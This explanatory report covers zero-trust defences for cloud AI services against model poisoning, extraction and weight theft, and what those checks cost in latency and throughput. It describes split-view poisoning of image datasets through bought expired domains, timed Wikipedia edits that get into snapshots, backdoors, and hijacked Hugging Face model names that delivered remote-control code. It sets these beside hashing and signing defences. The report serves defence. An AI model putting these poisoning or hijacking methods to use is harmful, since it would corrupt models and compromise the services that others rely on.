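# Zero-trust defences against model poisoning and model extraction in cloud AI services, and their cost in latency and throughput

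## Zero trust, poisoning, extraction and the path of a request

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no user, machine, file or network location is trusted until a check has established its identity, condition and permissions. A cloud AI service is a machine-learning model that one organisation runs in a data centre and others use over the internet. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) calls this arrangement AI-as-a-Service, in which consumers use a provider's model without building or maintaining the infrastructure.

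A cloud AI service faces the same attacks as any online service, plus some that target the model. In poisoning, an attacker corrupts what the model learns or the file that stores the model, so that it fails or misbehaves after release. In extraction, an attacker sends the finished model enough questions to build a copy from the answers. Zero-trust checks stop some versions of both attacks and miss others, and each check takes time or computing capacity that the service could otherwise use to answer customers.

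### From the perimeter to the single request

Organisations used to defend a boundary. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and anyone logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of machines and data. The usual reference on zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It explains why defending a boundary stopped working. An enterprise with several internal networks, remote offices, staff at home and rented cloud services has no single boundary to defend. An attacker who gets through a boundary can then move from machine to machine without further obstacles, which security engineers call lateral movement.

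The idea of zero trust predates the term. The US Department of Defense and its information systems agency published a strategy called "black core", which secured individual transactions instead of a perimeter. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, campaigned from 2004 against trusting a request because of the network it came from, and John Kindervag later coined "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. Google's BeyondCorp applied the principle across a large company. Employees could reach internal applications from any network, and access depended on the user and the device.

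Rose and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a perimeter with an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. They call this area an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint cannot apply rules to what happens beyond it, so the remedy is to move it closer to what it protects, which shrinks the zone behind it. In an AI service, the last access check is in front of the model, and the zone behind it includes the model's handling of every accepted prompt.

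### Tenets and components

SP 800-207 defines zero trust by seven tenets. In slightly shortened form:

1. All data sources and computing services count as resources. For an AI developer that takes in the training data, the model file and the server that runs it.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it takes place. A request from inside the building must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
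3. The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs. Permission to use one resource does not open another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It can take in the identity of the requester, the state of the requesting machine, the time, and deviations from the requester's usual behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security condition of all the machines it owns or works with.
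6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do) come before access and recur while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its machines, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that a given deployment may reach only in part. Even the tenet on sessions allows a requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently" rather than directly before the transaction.

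Three components implement the tenets. A policy engine compares each request with policy and with what the organisation knows about the requester, then grants, denies or revokes access. A policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing session credentials and ordering the connection to be opened or closed. The engine and administrator together form the policy decision point. The policy enforcement point sits in front of the resource, where it lets approved connections through, monitors them and ends them on the administrator's instruction. These components communicate over a control plane, which is separate from the data plane that carries the organisation's work. The engine draws on sources such as account records, certificates, the patch level of machines, activity logs and feeds of newly discovered threats.

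The way the engine weighs those inputs, which Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm, matters for AI services. A criteria-based algorithm requires a request to meet every item on a list, while a score-based algorithm adds weighted evidence into a confidence level and compares it with a threshold. Separately, a singular algorithm judges each request on its own, while a contextual algorithm also considers the requester's recent activity. Singular evaluation can be faster, but it can miss an attack that stays within the requester's permitted role. For example, if a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly opens more than 100, a contextual algorithm may raise an alert, whereas a singular one would accept each request. Contextual evaluation requires the engine to keep a record of every user and program, and the enforcement points to keep reporting to it.

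Rose and colleagues warn that delay at an enforcement point, or a failure to reach the decision point, harms any business that depends on the resource. They tell organisations to provision these components for the expected load or make them quick to scale. An attacker who floods the decision point can stop a service without touching the model. Replicating the components in several places reduces that risk but does not remove it.

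### Zero trust inside a cloud application

A modern cloud application consists of many small programs, called microservices, and a single user action can set off a chain of calls among them rather than one request to one resource. Chandramouli and Butcher (2023), in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, extend the NIST design to such applications in a companion publication, SP 800-207A, mainly by giving programs their own identities. An older network rule might allow one range of addresses to contact another on a given port, and administrators must rewrite it whenever a program moves to a different machine. A rule based on workload identity can give program A read-only access to the public pages of program B wherever either of them runs. They recommend keeping both kinds of rule, partly because existing regulations still require network rules.

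The enforcement points in this design are proxies, which intercept traffic. An ingress proxy handles requests that enter a cluster of machines from outside. A sidecar proxy sits beside each program and handles calls within the cluster, and an egress proxy handles calls that leave it. Software called a service mesh manages the proxies and distributes policy to them. Chandramouli and Butcher require that programs cannot bypass the proxies, that engineers can verify the proxies, and that the proxies work independently of the application's code.

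They then list five checks for a running application. The system encrypts the connection between any two programs. Each program proves its identity to the other with a short-lived cryptographic credential, and the system checks that policy allows the calling program to make the call. The system also authenticates the human user, with a second factor that resists phishing, and checks that this user may act on the resource.

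NIST's design gives up some strictness to reduce latency. Ideally, according to NIST, a program would authenticate itself for every request, but this would badly disrupt response times. Programs therefore authenticate once per connection, through mutual TLS (an encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates), and later calls reuse the connection. To limit the exposure, operators end connections when the certificate expires or after as little as 15 to 30 minutes. The system makes a similar compromise for users by exchanging a customer's outside credential for a signed local token, which each program can verify without going back to the identity provider. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide prepared with 24 collaborators, describes example implementations.

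In SP 800-207A, Chandramouli and Butcher exclude a further tier of policy that applies to the payload, meaning the content of the message. Web application firewalls, for example, enforce this kind of policy. The exclusion bears directly on AI services because their payload is the prompt and the answer, and both harmful training text and the questions of someone copying the model travel as payload.

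### The path of a prompt

When a customer's program sends a prompt to a language model, the prompt usually passes through the following steps, though the details vary between services.

A request arrives at a gateway, the service's ingress proxy, which receives the encrypted connection and rejects malformed requests. The gateway then checks the customer's identity. It reads their key or token, confirms that it is valid and belongs to an active account, and attaches a local token that the internal programs can verify. A policy decision follows, based on rules that may cover which models the account can use, from which countries, and how many requests it can make per minute. The enforcement point can apply simple rules from its own copy or call a separate decision service, which adds a trip across the network.

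In services that screen content, a classifier, often a smaller model, next checks the prompt for material that the provider prohibits. The prompt then goes to the model server, which holds the model's parameters in the memory of specialised processors such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The server reads the whole prompt, computes the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer and then produces the rest one token at a time, each depending on those before it. The response travels back through the gateway, in many services token by token as the model produces it. The service may also screen the response on the way. Finally, the service logs the account, the time, the length of the exchange and perhaps the text.

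Every step up to the response lies on the request path, which means it must finish before the user receives an answer. The log entry can be completed after that, and a program can analyse it a minute or a day later. A contextual trust algorithm depends on the history these entries provide.

The gateway resembles what Rose and colleagues call a resource portal. This form of zero trust needs no special software on the customer's machine, which suits a service with many outside customers but leaves the provider with little information about that machine. Rose and colleagues say that their tenets apply to work inside an organisation or with its partners, not to anonymous public services, and that even with registered customers an organisation can enforce only some of its policies. It can require strong passwords and a second factor, but it cannot inspect the customer's laptop or know what the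 customer does with an answer.

### The path of a training document

The document's journey takes weeks or months, and no customer waits for it.

Training data enters the system when a crawler copies a web page, a supplier delivers a dataset, or the provider keeps a conversation from its own service. Engineers store the collected documents, filter them, remove duplicates and save a fixed version of the dataset. They can then compute a cryptographic hash of that version, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. During training, a program with its own workload identity reads the stored data and adjusts the model's parameters, ideally on machines that have supplied attestation, which is signed evidence of the hardware and software they run. Training produces a model file containing the parameters. The developer can sign this file, and at deployment the model server can verify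 the signature before loading the parameters.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other US and foreign agencies published *AI Data Security*, which gives guidance on this route. It treats the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and gradual drift in the data as the main risks. Its recommendations include recording where data came from, using hashes to verify that data has not changed, digitally signing revisions, and using trusted infrastructure built on zero-trust principles.

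Protection also depends on the state of the data or model. Luqman and colleagues use the standard division into data at rest (in storage), in transit (on the network) and in use (in a processor's memory). Encryption readily protects data and models in storage and in transit. A model in use is harder to protect because the processor must read its parameters. The cloud providers' main answer is confidential computing, which isolates the running program in protected memory. Luqman and colleagues also find that the guarantees offered for models are mostly borrowed from those for data and no longer suffice. A trained model can leak information about its training data even if the provider kept that data encrypted throughout.

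A hash can show that a document has not changed since an engineer recorded it, but not whether the document was already harmful. If poisoned text enters at collection, it will pass every later integrity check.

### Poisoning, extraction and weight theft

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a common vocabulary for attacks on models. NIST (2025) issued it in March, and its publication page lists no later edition, only a corrected file from April 2025 and a notice in June of one further error. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker must control. It treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, and generative systems, such as language models, in separate parts, each with its own classes of attack and mitigations, and poisoning appears in both.

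Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker may try to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and considers it usually detectable, since ordinary accuracy scores fall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave when an input contains a trigger. In the first published demonstration, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the wrong label and then misclassified any image that carried it. Such a model behaves normally on images without the patch, which makes backdoors hard to detect by testing.

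NIST uses "model poisoning" only for attacks in which the adversary directly controls the model and its parameters. This report follows a wider usage that covers corrupting a model through its training data, training updates or stored file. In federated learning, many participants train locally and send updates to a central server, so a single participant can send a malicious one. The stored file matters whenever a company builds on a model that someone else trained. NIST describes robustness against poisoning through suppliers as a critical open problem.

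Defences against poisoning include filtering out suspicious examples, changing the training procedure so that a few examples have less influence, and inspecting the finished model. Filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data than against small, stealthy insertions. NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and also recommends access controls, provenance records and integrity attestation for it, all of which are zero-trust measures.

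Documented incidents show that attackers can poison a model without bypassing access controls. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, someone caused a family of ransomware to be misclassified by submitting many near-copies of it. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, so the attackers only had to send messages, emails and files, as the services allowed everyone to do.

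Model extraction targets the finished model. NIST defines it as submitting queries to learn about a model's architecture and parameters. According to work by Jagielski and colleagues that NIST summarises, recovering an exact copy is impossible in general, and even a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard to obtain, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. These results concern guarantees across all possible networks, but an attacker may need only a model that does similar work, or one part of the original. Some attackers compute parameters algebraically from the model's outputs, while others train a new model on those outputs. With language models, the second approach is called distillation, a legitimate technique that becomes extraction when done without permission. Attackers can also use what they learn about a model's internals to mount stronger attacks on it.

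In weight theft, an intruder copies a model's parameters from storage or a running server instead of inferring them from the model's answers. NIST leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to conventional cybersecurity and excludes them from its taxonomy. However, it counts as extraction some attacks that read a model through electromagnetic emissions or faults in memory chips, which have more in common with theft than with querying. The difference between theft and querying matters to defenders because zero trust was designed to keep intruders away from files, not to stop customers who are allowed to query the model.

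The following table marks the attacks on the two routes.

| Step | Attack that can occur there | What a zero-trust check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: gateway, identity check, policy decision | Extraction through a stolen or fraudulent account | The credential is valid and the account may use the model |
| Prompt: model server and response | Extraction through ordinary queries; weight theft by someone who controls the server | The calling program has permission; the server runs approved software |
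| Prompt: log | Data poisoning, if the provider later trains on conversations | Which account sent the text |
| Document: collection | Data poisoning at the source | Where the document came from |
| Document: storage | Data poisoning by alteration | The file matches its recorded hash |
| Document: training | Model poisoning through code or updates | Which programs and participants took part, on which machines |
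| Document: model file and deployment | Model poisoning by substitution; weight theft by copying | The file carries the developer's signature; only permitted programs can read it |

### Delay and capacity

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. A language model that sends its answer piece by piece needs a second measure, time to first token, which is the delay before the first piece arrives. If an answer has *n* tokens and the average gap between them is *t*, then

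$$\text{latency} = \text{time to first token} + (n-1)\,t$$

Where a check runs can affect latency more than how long it takes. Suppose a hypothetical service has a time to first token of 500 milliseconds and a gap of 20 milliseconds between tokens, so a 300-token answer takes about 6.5 seconds. A check that adds 5 milliseconds before the model starts lengthens the time to first token by 1% and the whole answer by less than 0.1%. A check that adds 5 milliseconds to every gap between tokens lengthens the whole answer by about a quarter.

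An average can hide a few very slow requests, so engineers also report tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests, commonly the slowest 1%. Each check added in sequence makes a slow request more likely. If a request passes through ten independent steps and each is slow one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one slow step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

Throughput is the number of requests or tokens that a service completes per second, and it cannot be inferred from latency alone. Looking up a permission on a separate machine may delay one request by 5 milliseconds, but the GPUs can process other customers' prompts in the meantime, so throughput stays the same. If a screening model runs on the same GPUs and takes 10% of their time, throughput falls by roughly 10%, even if the screening runs alongside the answer and users notice no delay when demand is low. When demand is high, the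 lost capacity makes requests queue for longer, and users do notice. Analysing logs after the answer has been sent adds no latency but still needs machines. A report that gives only the latency a defence adds may therefore omit most of the computing resources it uses.

Attackers can also target a service's capacity. NIST's taxonomy includes energy-latency attacks, which require only permission to send queries. An elaborate check that runs on every prompt gives these attackers another resource to exhaust.

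Checks also wrongly flag some legitimate requests. The share they flag is the false-positive rate, and even a low rate can affect many requests. At a million legitimate requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means a thousand are wrongly flagged. Rose and colleagues expect any new deployment to go through a tuning phase, during which the system denies requests it should approve and administrators adjust the criteria. For a provider with paying customers, that phase has a commercial cost that latency measurements don't include.

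### When the authorised party is the attacker

Zero trust works well for verifying who is making a request and whether an object has been altered. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the account has permission to access. They mainly have in mind stolen passwords and disloyal staff, and in those cases zero trust's narrow permissions at least limit the damage.

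An attacker targeting an AI model may not even need a stolen password. Someone who wants to copy a model can open an account, pay the bill and send prompts that each satisfy every rule. Someone who wants to poison a model can publish a page on their own website and wait for a crawler to collect it. The page's origin is genuine, and its hash will match. Narrowing permissions helps little here, because the attacker uses the permission to ask questions or publish text, which the service needs in order to work.

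Within SP 800-207, the contextual trust algorithm comes closest to addressing misuse by authorised parties. It looks for unusual patterns across requests, which can help because copying a model takes many requests. But the personnel officer in the NIST example normally accesses 20 to 30 records a day, while a customer of an AI service may have no stable pattern of use. A company launching a product can legitimately go from a hundred prompts to a million within a week, and an attacker copying a model can divide the requests among many accounts so that none stands out. Poisoned text offers even less history to examine, perhaps a single document from a source with no record of misuse. Defences against authorised parties who send harmful data or harvest answers therefore have to judge content and behaviour as well as identity, and those judgements are slower and more prone to error than verifying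 a signature.

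## Expired domains and reused model names: checking that files are what they claim to be

Hashes can stop some poisoning attacks in which someone replaces a file after the victim has decided to trust it. A victim who recorded the original file's hash can detect the swap without having to judge the content. But the builders of large image datasets mostly didn't record hashes, and many programs still fetch models by name alone. Accepting whatever a web address or repository name leads to repeats the old mistake of trusting a request because of the network it came from.

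### Datasets made of web addresses

The largest collections of captioned images are too big for their maintainers to distribute directly. LAION-5B's five billion images, for example, would fill several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy are further reasons not to redistribute the images. Maintainers instead publish an index that pairs web addresses with captions, and users download the images from the original websites. Two people who download the same dataset a year apart may therefore receive different images.

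Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could use expired domains to poison a dataset distributed as an index of image addresses and captions. Once a domain's registration lapses, anyone can register it and control what the server returns at every old address under it. The attacker can replace the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the index. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address.

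"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" covers ten datasets released between 2010 and 2022, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. The researchers looked up every domain in the datasets from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar would sell them and ranked those by images per dollar. According to the paper's text, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A table in the revised version, labelled 2023, gives lower minimums of 0.01% to 0.61%.

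Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, long enough for some of the first domains they visited to expire.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for no more than $60. To test whether so small a share could do damage, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. They replaced only images from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The attack changed the model's classification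 of a chosen image in 60% of attempts. With the same number of poisoned images, it made a safety filter label a chosen image as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time.

This attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To see whether people were still downloading the datasets, the team bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, and if at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. This strict filter still left more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They poisoned none, because their servers answered every request with a "not found" error.

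The researchers also checked whether anyone had already used the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They searched LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. They therefore showed that the attack was cheap and would have worked, but not that anyone had used it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

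Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead, so training datasets draw on those. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, often within minutes. But an edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon deletes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call the deliberate use of this timing "frontrunning".

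An attacker needs to know when the program will reach a given article. For the English Wikipedia, snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in numerical order, and the whole run took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the time at which a run starts, and the pace barely changes between runs. The attacker can therefore estimate the copying time of article *i* from the previous run:

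$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here *t*₀ is the start of the current run, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous one. The prediction was usually accurate to within about 30 minutes. The time of the previous copy is itself uncertain by about another 30 minutes, so a malicious edit may have to survive for an hour. About 32% of the edits that volunteers reverted lasted more than an hour.

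An edit made too early may be reverted before the snapshot program copies the article, and one made too late misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker with the best timing could have got malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into the snapshot. They based this on Wikipedia's edit history and made no edits themselves. Limits on how fast one person can edit would probably keep a real attacker below that figure, while repeated attempts on the same article would raise the chance of success. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher rate than English, with a maximum of 25.3%.

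### Published hashes and delayed snapshots

To prevent split-view poisoning, the maintainer computes a hash of each image when first collecting it and publishes the hash next to the web address. If the original image is *x* and the file that a user later receives is *x*′, the downloading program keeps the file only when

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

where *H* is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. A purchased domain is then useless for poisoning, because the attacker cannot construct a different image with the same hash.

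Publishing hashes does nothing unless a program checks them. In zero-trust terms, the hashes are part of a policy, and the program that checks them is an enforcement point. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the face datasets, already came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each, they found that only one script per dataset checked them.

After the team contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets (Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets) began to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still had no hashes when the team revised it.

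Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. A website that resizes, crops or re-encodes a picture changes its hash, even though a person would see the same picture. The team had kept the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and compared them with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online. If all those changes were harmless, that is the check's false-positive rate.

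A perceptual hash would keep more of the data because it stays nearly the same when someone makes small changes to a picture. COYO-700M came with such hashes, but they are weak protection, since an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original. A developer can avoid choosing between losing data and weak protection by downloading the images once and keeping a private copy with its own hashes. This takes storage, leaves any copyright problems unsolved, and protects only against changes made after the download.

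Wikimedia could counter frontrunning by copying articles in random order. To guarantee success, an attacker would then have to keep a malicious edit on the page for the whole run. Volunteers on the English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90%, of articles. Wikimedia could also delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime. Volunteers revert about half of vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would cut surviving vandalism by a factor of five. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

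Neither measure would catch an edit subtle enough for moderators to accept. Broad web crawls are even harder to protect because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare them against.

### Model names that change hands

Developers of AI services often start from a model that someone else trained, and many download it from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Each model there has a two-part name, the author followed by the model, and a line of code containing that name can fetch the latest version. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker could take over such names. When an author deletes an account, Hugging Face makes the author's name available again. An attacker can register it, create a model with the old model's name and wait for other people's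 software to fetch it.

If the author has deleted the account, software that uses the name fails for a time, and someone may investigate. Users get no such warning if the author first transferred the model to another organisation, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working. If the old organisation later deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirection stops and users receive the attacker's model without interruption.

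Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue in a few steps, and Google marks those it has verified as deployable. Several of the marked models came from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that opens a remote-control connection to their server. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container (an isolated software environment) running the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the server running the model. They also found vulnerable models in the catalogue of Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, and thousands of vulnerable open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

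Customers of these catalogues might never visit Hugging Face. They relied on the cloud provider's verification, but an attacker could later replace a model the provider had verified. The demonstration used a crude payload that security software might detect. A more patient attacker could use the same route to deliver a working model with a backdoor in its parameters and no suspicious code.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks deployment of those models. A daily scan could still miss a name that an attacker registers between checks. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no comparable change at either company. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

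They recommend that developers pin a model, so that the code requests an exact version by its identifier as well as its name. Hugging Face stores models with the version-control system Git, which derives version identifiers from a hash of the contents, so an attacker's replacement would not have the identifier the code requests. For important systems, they advise scanning the model and then copying it to storage that the organisation controls. Pinning protects a developer who initially chose a good version, but it does not show who published that version.

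### How model signing works

A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models, which they developed at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Publishers can use keys of their own or Sigstore, an open-source service that removes the need to look after a key for years. With Sigstore, the process runs as follows:

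1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model. These include the parameters, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The program writes the name and hash of each file into a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for instance at Google or GitHub. An automated training system can use its workload identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to this identity and soon expires.
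4. The program signs the whole manifest with the temporary key and saves the result in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
5. Sigstore records the event in a public transparency log, to which it can add entries but from which nobody can delete them.
6. Before using the model, the user's program checks the signature against the identity that the user expects. It recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest, and rejects the model if any of them differ.

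Signing the whole manifest once is safer than signing each file separately, because an attacker could combine separately signed parameters from one release with the configuration of another, and every file would still pass verification. Short-lived keys reduce the risk that someone uses a stolen key to sign malicious files for years. The log lets publishers watch for signatures someone else has made in their name.

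The signature can cover more than file hashes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes the claims a publisher might sign. An integrity claim covers only the hashes. A provenance claim also covers how the publisher made the model and from which inputs, such as a dataset and an earlier model. Publishers can also sign claims about the model's properties, such as its score on a test. In each case the user decides whose claims to accept and then checks the signature. An organisation can write this decision into a deployment policy, perhaps with other rules such as a ban on pickle, a file format that can execute code when a program opens it. The program that loads the model then acts as the policy enforcement point.

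Signing would defeat the takeover of a model name if the user's program checks that the signature matches the original publisher's identity. An attacker who registers the abandoned name can sign the replacement only under a different identity, but a program that accepts any valid signature would still let it through. The website must also not reassign a publisher's identity after the account is deleted. In a prototype that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, Kaggle signs each model automatically with the uploader's Kaggle identity. If a website using this design let a newcomer take over a deleted name and its identity, the newcomer's signatures would look like the old owner's.

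### Who signs, and who checks

Software publishers adopted Sigstore quickly, producing 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021 (*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, 2025). Nearly all of these came before there was a standard way to sign models. In April 2025, Google announced the first stable library for signing models, together with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes the Kaggle work as an experiment.

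Checking model signatures is less established than signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how model files reach the servers that run them, reports that operators still have to arrange the check themselves when a server downloads a model. The Sigstore project offers an add-on for Kubernetes, which is widely used software for running programs across many machines. The add-on verifies a model's signature before the program using the model starts. The software company Red Hat includes it in one of its products, but an operator has to install it and label the programs it should cover. Similarly, PubFig and FaceScrub published hashes that most download scripts did not read.

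### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since a particular identity signed them. CoSAI states that a signature does not guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training data and process. A few hundred poisoned web pages may be enough to backdoor a model, and a developer who unknowingly trains on them will still sign it.

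NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so an insider who altered a model between training and publication would get a genuine signature on the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, which would expose any change made in between. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a case in which an intern at ByteDance sabotaged internal models. Even signing right after training fails if the insider can interfere with training itself.

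Publishers sometimes sign only part of what determines a model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that a program wraps around a user's prompt. Developers often treat templates as ordinary settings and edit them after signing the parameters, so an attacker can change them while the signature on the parameters stays valid. The attack fails if the publisher signs the complete bundle, including the templates, and the user verifies all of it when running the model. The paper reports that this is rare on open model websites.

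Users also convert models, for instance by storing each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. This changes every hash, so the original signature no longer applies. Whoever converted the model has to sign the result, and the user has to trust them as well as the original developer.

CoSAI accepts that publishers may sign false claims. Its remedy is to stop trusting a publisher once a false claim is discovered, which protects later users but not the first ones. A file's signature also cannot show what happens after a program loads the file into memory. Hardware attestation addresses that problem.

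### The cost of checking at load time

A server checks a model when loading it and then answers requests from the copy in memory, so the check adds no time to requests. Hashing the files takes nearly all of the checking time, and verifying the signature takes a negligible amount. If the model has size *S* and the machine hashes at speed *h*, the check takes about *S*/*h*.

Sigstore published measurements from an early version of its model-signing tool, which it ran once on each of two machines. The largest model tested was Falcon-7B, at 14 GB. The last column scales the results up tenfold because a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, and the NGC catalogue includes a signed Llama 3.1 model of 131 GB.

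| Machine and method | Time to verify 14 GB | Hashing speed | Estimate for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, no parallel hashing | 11.8 s | 1.2 GB/s | 118 s |
| 48 virtual processors, parallel hashing | 1.8 s | 7.8 GB/s | 18 s |
| 2 virtual processors, no parallel hashing | 122 s | 0.11 GB/s | 20 min |
| 2 virtual processors, parallel hashing | 123 s | 0.11 GB/s | 21 min |

The estimates are rough. Parallel hashing splits the files into 1 GB pieces, so the 14 GB model could occupy only about 14 of the 48 processors. A 140 GB model could use all of them and might finish in less than 18 seconds if the storage could supply the data fast enough. Parallel hashing did not help on the small machine, which suggests that reading from storage was already the bottleneck.

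The delay matters when a service needs new servers quickly. If demand on a hypothetical service exceeds its capacity by 20 requests a second until an extra server is ready, a 118-second check adds 2,360 requests to the queue, while an 18-second check adds 360. The same delay applies when a server restarts after a failure. Operators can keep spare servers running with the model already loaded, but then they pay for GPUs that are idle most of the time.

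CoSAI recommends verifying a model after downloading it and, ideally, again immediately before loading it from disk into memory, to catch changes made in storage. Checking twice doubles the hashing time, but the first check can overlap with the download. If the network delivers the model at speed *b*, downloading first and hashing afterwards takes *S*/*b* + *S*/*h*, whereas hashing each piece as it arrives takes roughly the longer of those two times. At an assumed 1 GB/s for the network and the measured 1.2 GB/s for hashing, this cuts the total for 140 GB from 258 seconds to 140. The server must still wait for the last hash before it uses any of the model.

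Gan and Ghodsi move the hashing to the GPU. An ordinary hash function has to process a file in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Their system, Sentry, uses a Merkle tree instead. It cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them all at the same time on the GPU's thousands of small processing units, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Sentry hashes the copy in GPU memory that the model will run from, so it also detects any change an attacker made on disk or on the way to the GPU.

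On an ordinary processor, hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds. Sentry's fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the processor, depending on the model and the hash function, with the largest gain for SHA-3. With the more common SHA-256, for which modern processors have dedicated instructions, Sentry's designs were all between 1.1 and 30 times as fast. The processor hashed sequentially in these comparisons, and Sigstore's results suggest that a machine with many processors could achieve part of the improvement without a GPU.

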